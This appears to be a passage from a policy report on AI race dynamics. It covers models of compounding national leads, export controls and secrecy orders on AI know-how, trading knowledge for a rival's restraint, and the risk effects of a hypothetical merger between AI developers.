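Slowing down is riskier for a country if even a small lead tends to grow. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models a leading and a following economy once AI can do any human job. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it and in their hardware. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the first two gaps change as follows:

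- Growth of the quality gap = λx × quality gap + β × deployment gap
- Growth of the deployment gap = ρ × quality gap + λz × deployment gap

The two λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means that the gap shrinks as the follower imitates the leader. At −0.14, the gap halves in five years. A positive λx means that better AI helps its owner improve AI faster, so the quality gap widens on its own. β measures how much developers learn from deployment, and ρ measures how strongly an increase in quality speeds up deployment.

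A lead fades if λx + λz is negative and λx × λz is larger than β × ρ. If both λ values are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, the products are 0.0625 and 0.005, so the lead fades. If both λ values are −0.2 but β and ρ are both 0.9, the products are 0.04 and 0.81, so the lead grows even though each gap would shrink on its own.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs, regardless of the head start. A longer head start mainly widened the final gap. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month one.

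These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose for λx and aren't forecasts. The simulations drew λx uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about 62% of runs. In this model, a positive λx is enough to make a lead grow, and runs with a positive λx produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Someone who doubts that AI will keep accelerating its own improvement should expect leads to fade much more often than they did in the simulations.

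If leads fade anyway, a government loses little by using up its lead on safety. If leads tend to grow, it can still use most of its lead this way, because even a small remaining lead will grow back. Using up the whole lead is dangerous, because the rival's lead would then grow instead.

Followers have a reason to act early. Sytsma tested countermeasures that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's, in cases that would otherwise have ended in a hundredfold gap. The strongest package prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. A foreign government that expects AI to improve itself may therefore race harder, or try to disrupt the leader, while the gap is still small. The model estimates how much a leader could gain, but it leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control, so it does not show how safely a country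 could pursue that lead.

### Keeping know-how at home

A government can try to extend its lead by stopping knowledge from leaving the country. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies review patent applications. If an agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. More than 5,000 orders are in force. They have little effect on frontier AI because developers seldom try to patent their best training methods.

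American export controls apply to technical knowledge sent abroad and to technical knowledge shared with a foreign citizen inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. If the government controlled a training method, a developer might need a licence before a Chinese engineer in San Francisco could work on it, unless the engineer was a permanent resident.

Published information is generally exempt from export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models but left out open weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. A ban on publishing methods would also face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

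Export controls don't stop theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied more than a thousand files, of economic espionage for taking secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A government could require developers to guard against such thefts by vetting staff, recording who opens sensitive files and letting each engineer see only part of a training recipe. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but not how they protect algorithmic secrets.

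Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an important training method might fit on one page or in a departing employee's memory. Weights are much larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If a developer limited outgoing data to 100 megabits a second, a thief would need about two and a half days to copy that much.

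China is tightening its own controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the banned group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence.

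The draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy on computers overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). It would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Because of the exemption, the controls probably won't stop Chinese open-weight models from spreading.

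| Tool | Cost to safety research | Cost to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy orders | The inventor of a safety method can't publish it or ask outside experts to check it | Other countries can't tell what the government is holding back |
| Export controls on knowledge | Foreign researchers can't join some projects, and international work needs licences | Rivals may retaliate, and developers may treat staff as suspects because of their nationality |
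| Security duties | Staff and outside evaluators see less of the whole system, so they may miss a fault | Small, because protecting secrets threatens nobody, but rivals also find it harder to check for a slowdown |
| China's draft controls | Foreign researchers may have to test restricted models through an online service, without seeing the weights | Foreign users depend on officials' decisions about licences |

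The US government has already imposed secrecy orders on ordinary research. In 1978 it placed one on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, then withdrew it after the university protested.

How much a control damages trust depends on how rivals interpret it. China's commerce ministry described the draft revision of its export controls as routine and aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But the draft appeared soon after Beijing and Washington agreed to start talks on AI, and Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that the United States might retaliate (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026)).

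Security duties are the best of these tools. They make theft harder but leave a government free to share knowledge when it chooses. They also preserve the value of that knowledge in negotiations, because a rival won't make concessions to get something it can steal.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader may be able to buy a follower's restraint with knowledge, according to Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. They model two states trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the balance between them. Research also produces useful discoveries along the way, and sometimes accidents that hurt both states. The bargain works like this:

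1. The leader continues its research and the follower stops.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one. The gap between them stays the same.
3. The leader doesn't share the last discovery, which produces transformative AI.
4. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes research, the bargain ends and both are free to race.

The follower gets useful technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents. The leader is sure to finish first. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology.

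Paying the follower in cash can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the follower takes cash and stops researching, it falls further behind each year until it can no longer threaten to race. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying, so a follower that foresees this won't accept the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

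In the main example, research costs 1 per period and produces a discovery 40% of the time. One discovery in ten is transformative AI. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4. The leader and the follower both accept the bargain only when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one, the follower refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. If the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway.

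Lower stakes can make the bargain harder to reach. If the penalty for losing is 1 instead of 4, the follower accepts at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it has less to fear from a race.

The bargain fails under several other conditions:

- **Ordinary AI advances are too profitable.** Neither side will then give them up, whatever the gap. This may be the biggest obstacle, given how fast AI companies' revenue is growing.
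- **The follower can cheat secretly and expects the race to end soon.** If transformative AI is far off or accidents are costly, the bargain can survive even if the leader can't monitor the follower's research.
- **The follower can't see the leader's discoveries.** The leader can share on a fixed schedule instead, but a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share, which looks the same as cheating.

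The main historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology, but many other countries objected to giving up weapons without getting anything in return. The final text, which the UN approved in 1968, promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

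Security guarantees also helped, so the treaty was not the only cause. Some of the research that Stafford and Trager cite finds that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. The same could happen in AI, because a method for building a better medical model may also help build a dangerous one.

The model measures gaps by the number of discoveries, not in months, so it can't show whether China is at the right distance for the bargain. But a developer three months behind has a good chance of catching up and is likely to refuse. The bargain looks more promising with countries that are further behind and considering whether to enter the race. A leader could offer them safety methods, trained staff and access to useful models in return for staying out.

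### Combining the number of developers with the rules on know-how

Merger policy and secrecy policy affect each other. In the table, "closed" means each developer keeps its capability methods to itself. "Shared" means domestic developers can access one another's methods, while the government tries to keep those methods from foreign developers.

| | Racing | Oversight | Concentrated power | Leakage abroad |
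|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few developers, closed** | Often slower, but the prize stays large and foreign rivals still push | Few sites to inspect, but few developers to compare | Highest | Lowest |
| **Few developers, shared** | Slowest at home if sharing is immediate and complete | Simplest, though everyone may have the same blind spots | High, but no developer can monopolize the methods | Moderate, because one theft exposes everyone's methods |
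| **Many developers, closed** | Usually fastest | Many sites to inspect, but inspectors can compare different approaches | Lowest among developers, though chip owners remain powerful | Moderate, because there are more targets but each holds only part of the knowledge |
| **Many developers, shared** | Slow if sharing is immediate and complete, otherwise fast and close | Methods are easy to compare, but there are many sites | Low, with the same dependence on chip owners | Highest |

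Leakage depends on how many developers there are and how much know-how they share. If each developer has a 5% chance of a serious theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with two developers and 23% with five. A theft exposes one company's methods if developers keep their know-how secret, but all of the companies' methods if they share everything.

The United States now has several developers with mostly closed methods. This combination usually makes racing worse than any other, but it is also the easiest to change. A government can later add a common speed limit, allow a merger or require sharing, but it would struggle to split a merged developer and can't take back methods that have reached a foreign rival. Until it has better evidence, it should keep capability methods closed, spread safety methods and work on a common speed limit.

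### A merger of two developers out of five

In a hypothetical case, a country has five developers, A to E, and D and E want to merge. A is careful. It leads everyone else by three months and spends two of those months testing each new model. A foreign developer, F, is also three months behind A and releases its weights. The merged company would be only one month behind A. D and E promise to close E's research programme.

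If each of the six developers has a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the total yearly risk is 11.4%. Closing E's programme would lower it to 9.6% if nothing else changed. But with a rival one month behind, A could no longer test for two months and keep its lead. If the closer race raised the yearly chance to 4% at both A and the merged company, the total would be 13.3%. The merger would reduce the total risk only if the chance at those two developers stayed below about 3%.

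F also weakens the safety case for the merger, because it would keep racing in E's place, but it strengthens D and E's legal case. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) warns that cheaper open-weight models could undercut American developers' prices. If officials count F as a competitor, the merger may look harmless under competition law.

| Choice | Decision | Facts that would reverse it |
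|---|---|---|
| The deal | Oppose it | A keeps its testing time, F joins a verified limit on speed, and an independent monitor can limit the merged company |
| Disclosure | Give the regulator confidential access to D's and E's unreleased models | The regulator can't protect what it learns, in which case an independent evaluator should do the work on the companies' premises |
| Safety methods | Pay D and E to license them free to every domestic developer, and offer suitable ones to F | Tests show that a method also makes models much more capable, or that its details help people evade safeguards |
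| Review | Look at the case again in six months | F comes within a month of A or E runs short of money, either of which should bring the review forward |

If the authority blocks the merger, it cannot attach conditions to an approval. It could instead offer D and E a joint safety laboratory, with advance legal clearance and public funding, in return for the access and licences. If a court allows the merger, the government should seek the same terms in a settlement, along with a date for closing E's programme.

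F needs different safety methods from the other developers because it releases its weights, and users can delete a filter from a model they download. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo, so that method is more useful to developers that release their weights.

Six months is a short time for a merger authority, but F could close its entire gap in that time. E's finances could change the answer even sooner. If E is about to fail, its chips and researchers will go elsewhere even if D doesn't buy it. Selling E to A might then be safer, because A is the careful developer and the sale would lengthen its lead, but it would also give A more power. The government should decide which buyers it would accept before E runs out of money.
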